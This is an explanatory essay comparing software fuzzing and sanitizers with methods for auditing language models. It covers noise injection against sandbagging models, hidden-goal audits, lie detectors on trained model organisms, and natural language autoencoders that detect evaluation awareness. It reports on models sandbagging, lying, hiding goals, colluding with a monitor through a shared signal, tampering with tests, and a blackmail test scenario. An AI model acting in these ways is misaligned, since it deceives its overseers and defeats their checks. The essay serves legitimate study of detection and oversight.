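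This is hard to reconcile with the fivefold improvement that Tice and colleagues found in a locked mathematics model. They changed the weights rather than the activations, and their problems were easier. The length of the answer may also matter, because the noise must break the lock while leaving every step of the reasoning intact. If each step has a 90% chance of surviving, a 20-step answer survives only about 12% of the time. Tice and colleagues expected that the effect might be weaker on harder tests, which rely on more fragile abilities.

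The most demanding test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where Taylor and colleagues ran an adversarial game. A red team trained five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging in this way. It classified only one of the five correctly, or two once it was allowed to train them. The blue team didn't use noise. Taylor and colleagues tried noise on Cedar and Oak afterwards, when everyone already knew that these were the sandbagging models.

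The average φ was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the ratios varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and 36% of the others. The ratio was typically about 2 in models that Taylor and colleagues had only prompted to sandbag. The red team had trained Cedar to copy a weaker model's output probabilities, which may leave less of a separate sandbagging mechanism for noise to disrupt.

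Taylor and colleagues also found a more basic problem with the oracle. φ rose with how far each model's performance had fallen below that of the model it was built from (a correlation of 0.74). The trend was much the same when they supplied the password, which stopped the models from sandbagging. Training a model for one purpose can accidentally make it worse at another, and noise seems to undo some of that damage too. The assumption that noise won't help an honest model therefore holds only if that model is already performing near its best. A rise in the score is evidence of unused ability, whether the cause is sandbagging or accidental damage from training.

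Adding noise is still useful to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, but another method worked better in the same game and needed fewer resources. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from a test restored their full performance on that test. Like noise, this training sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for proving that a model was sandbagging.

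### Looking for a hidden goal

When researchers search a model for a hidden goal, they have no known correct answers to check its outputs against. The best figures for this case come from an earlier auditing game, which inspired the one at the UK institute. As Taylor and colleagues recount, Marks and colleagues (2025) had a team train a hidden objective into a model and asked other teams to work out what it was. Among other methods, researchers tried adding noise to this model. They added the same random vector to the middle-layer activations at every token, then asked questions such as what would explain the model's odd behaviour. At the best noise strength they tried, about 0.7% of the answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

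If each answer has an independent probability *p* of revealing the goal, the chance of at least one revealing answer in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

With noise at the best strength, the rate is 0.7% and the auditor needs about 427 answers. Without noise, the auditor needs about 1,996, taking 0.15% as the middle of the range. Noise therefore reduces the sampling by nearly four-fifths, but only if the auditor already knows the best strength. Trying five strengths with 427 answers each would take 2,135 answers, slightly more than sampling the unaltered model.

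Either number is practical, since a computer can produce a few thousand short answers quickly. Recognising the right ones is harder. Among 427 noised answers, about three would reveal the goal. If 5% of the rest describe some other goal that the model doesn't have, the auditor would have about 21 false answers alongside the three true ones. Repetition might help if the true answers agree with each other and the false ones don't. But a model may also repeat a false answer, such as a familiar science fiction idea about what an AI would want.

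Tests of other methods for extracting secrets often make the secret easier to identify than it would be in practice. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to conceal a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. A second model then guessed the secret from the evidence each method produced. It was told what sort of secret to expect, and for gender it had only two options. The most effective methods in the comparison needed no access to the trained model's internals. One started that model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue.

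*Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) tested detection methods on 324 pairs of models. Each pair had one benign model and one that misbehaved only when it was unlikely to be caught, and the methods had to identify the second using only inputs on which both behaved identically. Adding noise was the most effective of the five strategies tested, identifying 98% of the misbehaving models. But the tester knew that exactly one model in each pair was bad and only had to decide which reacted more suspiciously, so random guessing would get half of the pairs right. An auditor with a single model has no benign model to compare it with.

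Some secrets are easy to check once the model has produced a candidate. Suppose an AI monitor ignores another AI's harmful work whenever that work contains a signal the two share. An auditor can add each candidate signal to harmful work and see whether the monitor stops objecting. Adding noise to the model would be valuable here even if only one candidate in 10,000 were correct. For a vaguer secret, such as a long-term goal, the auditor has to find some other evidence.

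The 0.7% figure may not be typical. The model was trained to resist attempts to make it reveal its goal, which may have given it something like a reflex against certain topics. A model that keeps a secret by reasoning about what to say might be easier to disrupt, much as alcohol impairs a person's planning more than their reflexes. The researchers also tried only one way of adding noise to the activations, so another layer or type of noise might have worked better. These are reasons to keep testing the method, but they don't show that it works on models that keep secrets.

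### Models that notice the noise

Language models can often detect noise added to their activations, whereas a program can't detect that it is being fuzzed unless a programmer has written code to check for that. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) describe tests at the research organisation LawZero on eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. The disturbance was either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and is sometimes used in training. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

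The models might have picked the right sentence only because the disturbance drew them towards it. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still get at least 95% of these questions right, so this pull alone can't explain the result.

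The models did almost as well when given a single sentence, with no other to compare it to. When the sentence was undisturbed, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. With Gaussian noise at the top of the usable range, most models reported one at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo 3.1 32B was an exception. It could locate noise accurately but rarely answered "yes" when asked whether there was any, so a "no" answer is weak evidence that a model hasn't detected the noise. Olmo could already locate disturbances better than chance before any chat training, so this ability doesn't seem to depend on developers teaching models about themselves.

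None of this shows that models recognise noise in an actual search. Fornasiere and colleagues asked the models directly about the disturbance, offered a choice of answers, and added noise to only one sentence, leaving the text around it undisturbed. Noise in the weights affects everything the model processes, so there is no undisturbed text for comparison. The experiments also didn't test whether a model that detects noise then behaves differently.

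If some models can detect the noise, it could become one more cue for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A large rise in the score would still be evidence of unused ability, because the model has produced the correct answers. A flat score would be harder to interpret. The model might have no hidden ability, the noise might have missed the mechanism that hides the ability, or the model might have detected the noise and continued to underperform.

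## What counts as a finding when nothing crashes

When a program crashes, the operating system stops it and reports an error that the fuzzer can catch. Manès and colleagues note that detecting a crash this way requires no extra code in the program. The tester doesn't need to know what the program is for, and two testers who run the same input on the same build will nearly always agree on whether it crashed. There is no comparable signal when a language model's activations represent a dangerous plan. A rise in test scores after adding noise is a similar signal, but it reveals only unused ability. To look for anything else, a researcher searching a model's internals must first decide what counts as a finding.

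### Bugs that don't crash

Crashes reveal only some of a program's bugs. A tax program that subtracts an allowance twice prints the wrong figure and ends normally. Many memory errors are silent too. Manès and colleagues describe a program that writes past the end of a buffer and overwrites an address stored nearby. If the new value is another valid address, the program may run to the end and return a wrong result without the fuzzer detecting the error. *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) calls the choice of oracle, the check that decides whether a run has failed, the foremost challenge in fuzzing.

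Sanitizers make some of these silent errors visible. AddressSanitizer, which has been part of two major compilers since 2011, keeps a record of which memory a program may use. As *Tech-ASan* (2025) explains, one "shadow" byte describes each group of eight ordinary bytes. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight, a positive number *k* means only the first *k*, and a negative number means none. The compiler adds code that checks the shadow byte before every read and write.

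Suppose a program reserves 13 bytes for a name, and a faulty loop writes 14. The 13 bytes fill one group of eight and the first five places of the next, so the two shadow bytes are 0 and 5. The fourteenth byte would go in the sixth place of the second group, where only the first five are allowed, so the check stops the program and reports the error. Without the check, the extra byte might land in unused space and do no harm during the test.

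AddressSanitizer also surrounds each object with forbidden strips of memory called redzones, and delays the reuse of freed memory so that it can catch a program still using it. The checks slow programs by 73% on average and require about 3.4 times the memory, according to *MallocSan* (2026). They also miss some errors, including writes that jump over a redzone and writes that spill from one field to another inside the same object, according to *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018). Other sanitizers check for uninitialised memory, undefined arithmetic, or two threads that use the same data at once.

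These sanitizers all check general rules that don't depend on a program's purpose. To find out whether a program gives the right answer, testers often compare several answers. A **differential oracle** runs the same input through two programs that should behave identically. If two compilers translate the same program and one version prints 42 while the other prints 40, at least one compiler is wrong, provided the language allows only one answer. Donaldson recounts that a tool called Csmith found hundreds of bugs in two C compilers this way. This method would miss a bug that both compilers shared.

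A **metamorphic oracle**, such as the picture comparison for testing graphics compilers, needs only one program and a known relationship between its outputs for related inputs. One of Donaldson's favourite examples is a database test. Suppose column *c* of a three-row table contains 3, 8 and a missing value. The tester asks for the rows where *c* > 5 is true, then those where it is false, then those where it has no answer because the value is missing. Together, the three queries should return every row exactly once. If they return only two rows, the database has a bug.

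Most fuzzing in practice uses neither kind of comparison. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects, using small programs called drivers that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, inspected 1,068 drivers from 127 projects and found that 63.9% had no explicit oracle. Another 34.4% contained assertions or deliberate aborts, but half of these only checked that the driver itself was running properly, so 81.1% of all the drivers had no functional oracle, meaning a check that the code under test behaves correctly. However, OSS-Fuzz builds drivers with sanitizers by default, so even a driver with no explicit oracle can catch many memory errors.

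Qian and colleagues then had language models add metamorphic oracles to ten drivers. For a library that reads XML files, such an oracle could check that adding an attribute to an element raises its attribute count by one. The resulting 6,228 working variants triggered 1,528 distinct crashes in three-hour campaigns, while the original ten drivers had triggered two. All but 62 of the new crashes were failed assertions, some of which may be false alarms caused by mistakes in the added oracles. The researchers had already discarded more than 4,000 variants, nearly all because they crashed in more than 0.01% of runs, which usually means that the oracle is wrong. So software testers also can't be as sure that a failure is a real bug when an oracle has to describe what a program should do.

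### What a claim of deception depends on

A fuzzing oracle judges a single run, and Manès and colleagues limit it to rules whose violation is observable in that run. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Calling a model's state deceptive in this sense is a different kind of claim, because it depends on what the model believes, what it is aiming at and what it would do in other circumstances.

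Suppose a model tells a programmer that a file contains no errors when it contains one. The model may have missed the error, it may have learned in training to reassure people, or it may have detected the error and answered falsely so that the programmer would release the faulty code. The answer is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to know whether the model had detected the error and what it would have told a programmer who already knew about it.

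Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. An observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. Biologists can guess that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. Nobody knows with similar confidence what a language model wants, if anything, so its actions are consistent with many combinations of beliefs and goals. In a plain conversation, the model also has no actions apart from its words. We might see a person who claims to be ill at the beach, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two conflicting statements, and it may be unclear which reflects its belief.

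Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception because researchers can often deal with simpler kinds of deception by observing behaviour. Flattery, for example, misleads people, but a developer can measure how often a model flatters users and train it to do so less. A model that deceives strategically, however, might behave well whenever someone measures it.

### Three problems with labelling deception

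To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the existing examples aren't good enough, for three reasons.

Deception can be a reflex or a strategy. A stick insect deceives predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One way to investigate the dog's behaviour is to see whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical.

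Some models in deception research may be more like an opossum playing dead than a poker player bluffing. One gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, which looks like a trained response rather than an attempt to make Alice believe something. A harder case is a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have learned to write harshly about some people without representing why. Smith and colleagues think the second is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say the question needs investigation.

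Chat models have historically been reluctant to deceive, so researchers often give them a fictional part to play. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it also described its upright posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part rather than trying to deceive the user.

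Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. This shows that the model can recognise the prompts as artificial when asked, but not that it did so when it answered the President.

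The same doubt applies to a widely used test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, makes an illegal trade on a tip and then lies to its boss. In a third test, the model is given a biology question, told that the right answer will help the user build a weapon, and instructed to reply with a single letter. Its designers counted a wrong answer as deceptive if the model would normally answer correctly. But when Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B, the model frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. It seems to have been trying to compromise between refusing and following the instruction to reply with one letter. Or it may have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to leave out the explanation.

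**Changed beliefs.** Researchers often use one prompt to establish what a model believes, then assume it believes the same thing under another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it say otherwise without strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling a jailbreak. After a MASK scenario, by contrast, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect, which counts against the idea that it was only obeying instructions. Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen, in which case saying so wasn't a lie. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model determined to keep up a lie would also resist questioning.

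The Qwen result also limits what researchers can learn by varying a prompt. Changing what the listener knows and comparing the model's answers is much like using a metamorphic oracle. But the new prompt may change the belief the researcher is trying to test, whereas the database tester knows that the table stays the same between queries.

### Ways around the labelling problems

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each one useful but insufficient alone.

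Researchers could instead look for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing the opposite, whatever its purpose. Examples are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception, and combining a detector with follow-up questions could catch strategic deception too. But similar problems arise, since a model may give a false answer by reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as falsehood, and a prompt can still change what the model believes. This approach could also miss cases like the loan model, where an unkind summary can mislead its reader without containing a false sentence.

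Written reasoning is a better source of labels for current models, since a model that writes down its intention to deceive leaves little doubt. However, this approach labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down that intention. A detector could also do well on this test just by recognising words about deceiving people. Relying on written reasoning will become a bigger problem if models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2.

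Fine-tuning lets researchers choose what to try to plant in a model organism, but it trains what the model does, not necessarily what it believes. Researchers can try to plant a belief by training the model on documents that treat it as true, but this sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims. To check whether it worked, they need the same tests of belief that they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes the deception more realistic, but also makes the belief harder to verify.

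Natural behaviour may provide clearer evidence when a model both acts and talks. If a coding agent alters a test so that its program passes, that action may contradict its own report. But suspicious behaviour in real tasks has many possible explanations besides strategic deception, including simple reflexes, and Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

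The remaining option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on the strategic kind. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can show that it does without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim that it will fail. They don't consider the labelling problems impossible to solve, and recommend ruling out role-play in existing tests and studying how models' beliefs change with context.

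### An attempt to verify beliefs first

The most thorough attempt to deal with these problems is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It defines a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. It examines seven families of existing model organisms and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Taylor and colleagues had written that their own sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

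Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately failed mathematics questions in English, invented citations, promoted themselves, gave Anthropic researchers flattering feedback, or dodged requests that could increase animal suffering.

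1. They wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour. The instructions told the model to think about it openly in its written reasoning but deny it in its answers.
2. They generated about 2,000 questions for each organism and collected responses from a model that had these instructions.
3. A second model made small corrections to the responses. They then removed the instructions and trained the organism on the corrected responses.
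4. In the tests, they discarded responses in which the organism's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.
5. They gave some of the organisms unfamiliar tasks on which the belief would matter. For example, a French translation of "I was very pleased" has a different ending if the speaker is a woman.

In the translations and similar tasks, the gender organisms used the planted belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of unfamiliar questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. An organism can answer some of these questions properly without using the belief, so a perfect score isn't the right standard. The results make it less likely that the behavior is a simple reflex, but Cooney and colleagues call the verification only probabilistic.

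Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. The first was a judge model that read the written reasoning and the answer. The second was a probe on activations from the answer itself, and the third was a probe on activations as the model replied to "did you lie?". The fourth looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. For comparison, they also ran the detectors on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia.

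The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.50 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
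|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The two measures suggest that part of the drop comes from the cut-off for calling something a lie. With an AUROC of 0.75, the probe on the answer still ranks most lies above most honest answers, yet its balanced accuracy is close to chance. Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off so that each of the three detectors flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and that setting evidently didn't suit the trained liars. A better cut-off would help, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would still be far from reliable.

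An ordinary Qwen model, given the gender instructions without the training, served as a control to separate the effect of training from that of the task. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this model, so its poor performance on the trained version probably came from the training. The other two detectors in the table were at chance even without the training, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie.

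Cooney and colleagues also found mistakes in earlier tests. An earlier study had reported that the probe on the answer caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. In their replication, after they corrected how the released code set the cut-off, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on a set of role-playing prompts. Their automated check also disagreed with 34% of the labels for supposed lies in one set of answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. Many of the questions seem to have had wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so a model marked as lying may have been right.

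Checking beliefs first makes these results easier to interpret than earlier ones, but it is also circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so the researchers can only include models that some method has already caught lying. The most dangerous ones might leave no such evidence. All 13 organisms also came from two closely related models, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors can't yet support a confident claim that a model lacks a particular goal, though they might help in an audit alongside other tools.

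### False alarms when real cases are rare

Even a detector far better than these would produce mostly false alarms when searching for rare events. If 10 of a million transcripts are dangerous, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,000 false alarms.

- The detector raises 9 true alarms.
- It also raises 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.
- The share of true alarms is 9 / 10,009, or about 0.09%.

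This imaginary detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.945, higher than any in the table. For half of its alarms to be true, it could wrongly flag only 9 of the 999,990 harmless transcripts, or about one in 111,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is this low would take about 333,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm. Fuzzing researchers tolerate far fewer alarms. Qian and colleagues treated crashes in more than 0.01% of runs as a sign of a faulty oracle, and the imaginary detector's false alarm rate of 1% is a hundred times that.

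A second detector could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and 8 true ones would remain, few enough to read. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a story about a lying spy might set off both detectors. Reviewers could also start with the transcripts that score highest, which would work well if the dangerous ones were near the top.

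False alarms are much less of a problem when an audit asks whether a particular model has a hidden goal. If one in ten models had such a goal, and a detector had the same error rates on whole models as on transcripts, about 91% of its alarms would be true. So a detector that is nearly useless for finding a few bad transcripts among a million might still help an auditor choose which models to investigate.

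### Whether a sanitizer for cognition is possible

AddressSanitizer stops a program when it detects a memory error that might otherwise go unnoticed. A similar check inside a neural network might flag deceptive reasoning even when the model's output looks harmless. This would work across different situations only if some feature of the activations consistently differed when the model was deceptive.

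There are reasons to think such a signal could exist. Smith and colleagues describe an easy case in which a model has a feature that must be active whenever the model lies. A feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever makes them, would also help. Current models already have something like a shared mechanism, since they usually have to write out a complicated deceptive plan to carry it out. Cooney and colleagues compared open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This may mean that lying becomes easier to detect as models get more capable, although the comparison covered only prompted lies.

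AddressSanitizer is also valuable even though it misses whole classes of error, and a check on a neural network could be similarly narrow. For the gender organisms, it might flag cases in which the model uses information about the user while denying that it has any. This check wouldn't require a theory of the model's ultimate aims, but someone would still have to find a reliable way to detect when the model is using the information.

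A program allocates a specific amount of memory, so AddressSanitizer can record exactly which bytes are out of bounds. The argument against an equivalent tool for trained networks is that nothing in a network marks where honest reasoning ends. A natural language autoencoder translates activations into readable text and back, but someone still has to judge whether the text describes deception.

There may also be no signal common to all cases of deception. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a separate search through possible moves. They don't think language models work exactly this way, but deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behavior that doesn't correspond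 to any single thing inside it. By default, they expect simple, reflexive deception to have a different mechanism in each case. A probe trained on one kind might then miss the others.

Narrow checks therefore look more achievable than a general sanitizer for deception. A check that detects when a model denies information it is using could still catch a lie nobody had thought to look for, but not a kind of danger nobody has described yet.

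## Reading internal states as text

A narrow check can only find the kind of lie its designers chose to look for. Researchers can avoid making that choice by having a second model describe an activation in plain English, then reading the description for anything worrying. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes such descriptions. Nobody tells an NLA what to look for, so it is the fullest attempt so far at an open-ended search of a model's internal states. But it has no oracle, because nobody has a correct description to compare with its output.

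### How an NLA works

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The **verbaliser** receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a short text about it. The **reconstructor** tries to recover the activation from that text alone.

1. The researchers choose one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and collect its activations on a large body of text. They scale each activation to length one.
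2. They give both models a head start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.
3. The verbaliser writes texts about new activations, and the reconstructor turns each text back into an activation.
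4. The researchers train the reconstructor to reduce its error. They also use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour texts that lead to small errors, with a penalty for drifting too far from its writing style after the head start.
5. They repeat the last two steps many times.

If *h* is an activation, *V*(*h*) the text and *R*(*V*(*h*)) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance

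*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The head start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

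Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. If the verbaliser wrote "blue" for every activation about medicine and the reconstructor learned this code, the reconstruction would be no worse. In some early runs without the head start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished NLAs for such private codes, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

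A text can have an ordinary meaning and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a text which states that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to identify the activation. If someone then replaced the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. Miller's rule for Unix utilities similarly failed to detect wrong output.

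### Looking for unspoken evaluation awareness

The most careful use of NLAs so far has been to study evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA's text for one activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

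Nobody can observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken such a belief and checked whether the NLA readings changed in the same direction.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grader model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, rather than just describing a question's format. For example, "GPQA-style question", which refers to a science benchmark, counted, but a mention of an Indian chemistry exam didn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

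One positive description out of 50 was enough to flag a transcript, so even rare grading mistakes could cause many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. An agreement rate of 97% doesn't rule that out. Applying the same procedure to real use provides better evidence that false alarms are rare.

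Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with three kinds of real traffic: coding sessions inside Anthropic, randomly chosen user conversations, and user conversations flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks. The procedure flagged 2 of the 50 coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. The team treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

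Two transcripts out of 50 give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary coding. The 26% on SWE-bench is much harder to attribute to noise, and some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned that benchmark by name.

The second change was steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed a vector, the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt, and added or subtracted it at every layer. On all six evaluations, adding the vector raised the rate of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the rate, even on two knowledge tests where the model never mentioned being tested. They also re-examined transcripts from an earlier audit in which researchers had subtracted the vector at increasing strengths on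 nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested to begin with. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the NLA readings and the model's own remarks about being tested.

Third, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four isomers it was. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

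### What the changes can show

This procedure works like a metamorphic oracle, but its prediction is much looser. The database tester knows exactly how many rows to expect, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could predict only whether the flagged rate would rise or fall. A rise from 3% to 4% would satisfy their prediction even if the model's confidence that it was in a test had risen from 10% to 90%.

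They accept this limit and say the readings aren't calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and the threshold of one description in 50 was arbitrary. They recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations or conditions.

In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA readings indicated suspicion of a test less often than the model's own writing mentioned one, so the measured rate was clearly too low. Random sampling explains part of the gap. If a remark about testing takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, 50 random tokens have only about a 22% chance of including any of it. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention testing. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. Reading every token would reduce the sampling problem, but it is impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000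 tokens because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

Šekrst and Geld object that the three changes can't show that the NLA has detected a *belief* about being tested. A state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the changes in the same way. The objection seems right about the realistic prompts, since the rewriting removed the lettered options along with other signs of a test. It is weaker against the comparison with flagged user conversations, which had low rates even though they can resemble alignment tests in content.

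The steering result is harder to judge. The steering vector came from a statement about testing, so it probably has little to do with lettered options. But adding it may put the idea of testing into the activations, where the NLA then detects it. That would show that an NLA can detect the idea when it is present, but not what the readings meant in the unsteered model. Researchers could test the format explanation more directly with prompts that look artificial but come from real users, such as exam questions that students paste in as homework. Low readings on these prompts would count against it.

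A researcher could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this. When asked, the model might notice clues it had missed while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. They present NLAs as one alternative and mention that probes might also work.

### False details and the case for reading themes

NLAs often describe things that aren't in the text the model has read, an error researchers call confabulation. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

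Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller Claude model to split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into individual claims and check each against the source text. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

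Defenders of the method advise users to read NLA descriptions for themes, give repeated claims more weight, and treat what they find as hypotheses to check by other means. They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. A model asked whether the user seems Russian might guess that the answer is yes, but an NLA gets no such cue. When NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian during an English conversation, Anthropic's researchers followed the lead and eventually found faulty training data.

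The defence is reasonable for producing leads, but repetition is weaker evidence that a claim is true than it seems. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it may repeat its own mistakes. These accuracy figures also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Safety researchers care about claims about what the model is planning or suspecting, which might be more or less accurate.

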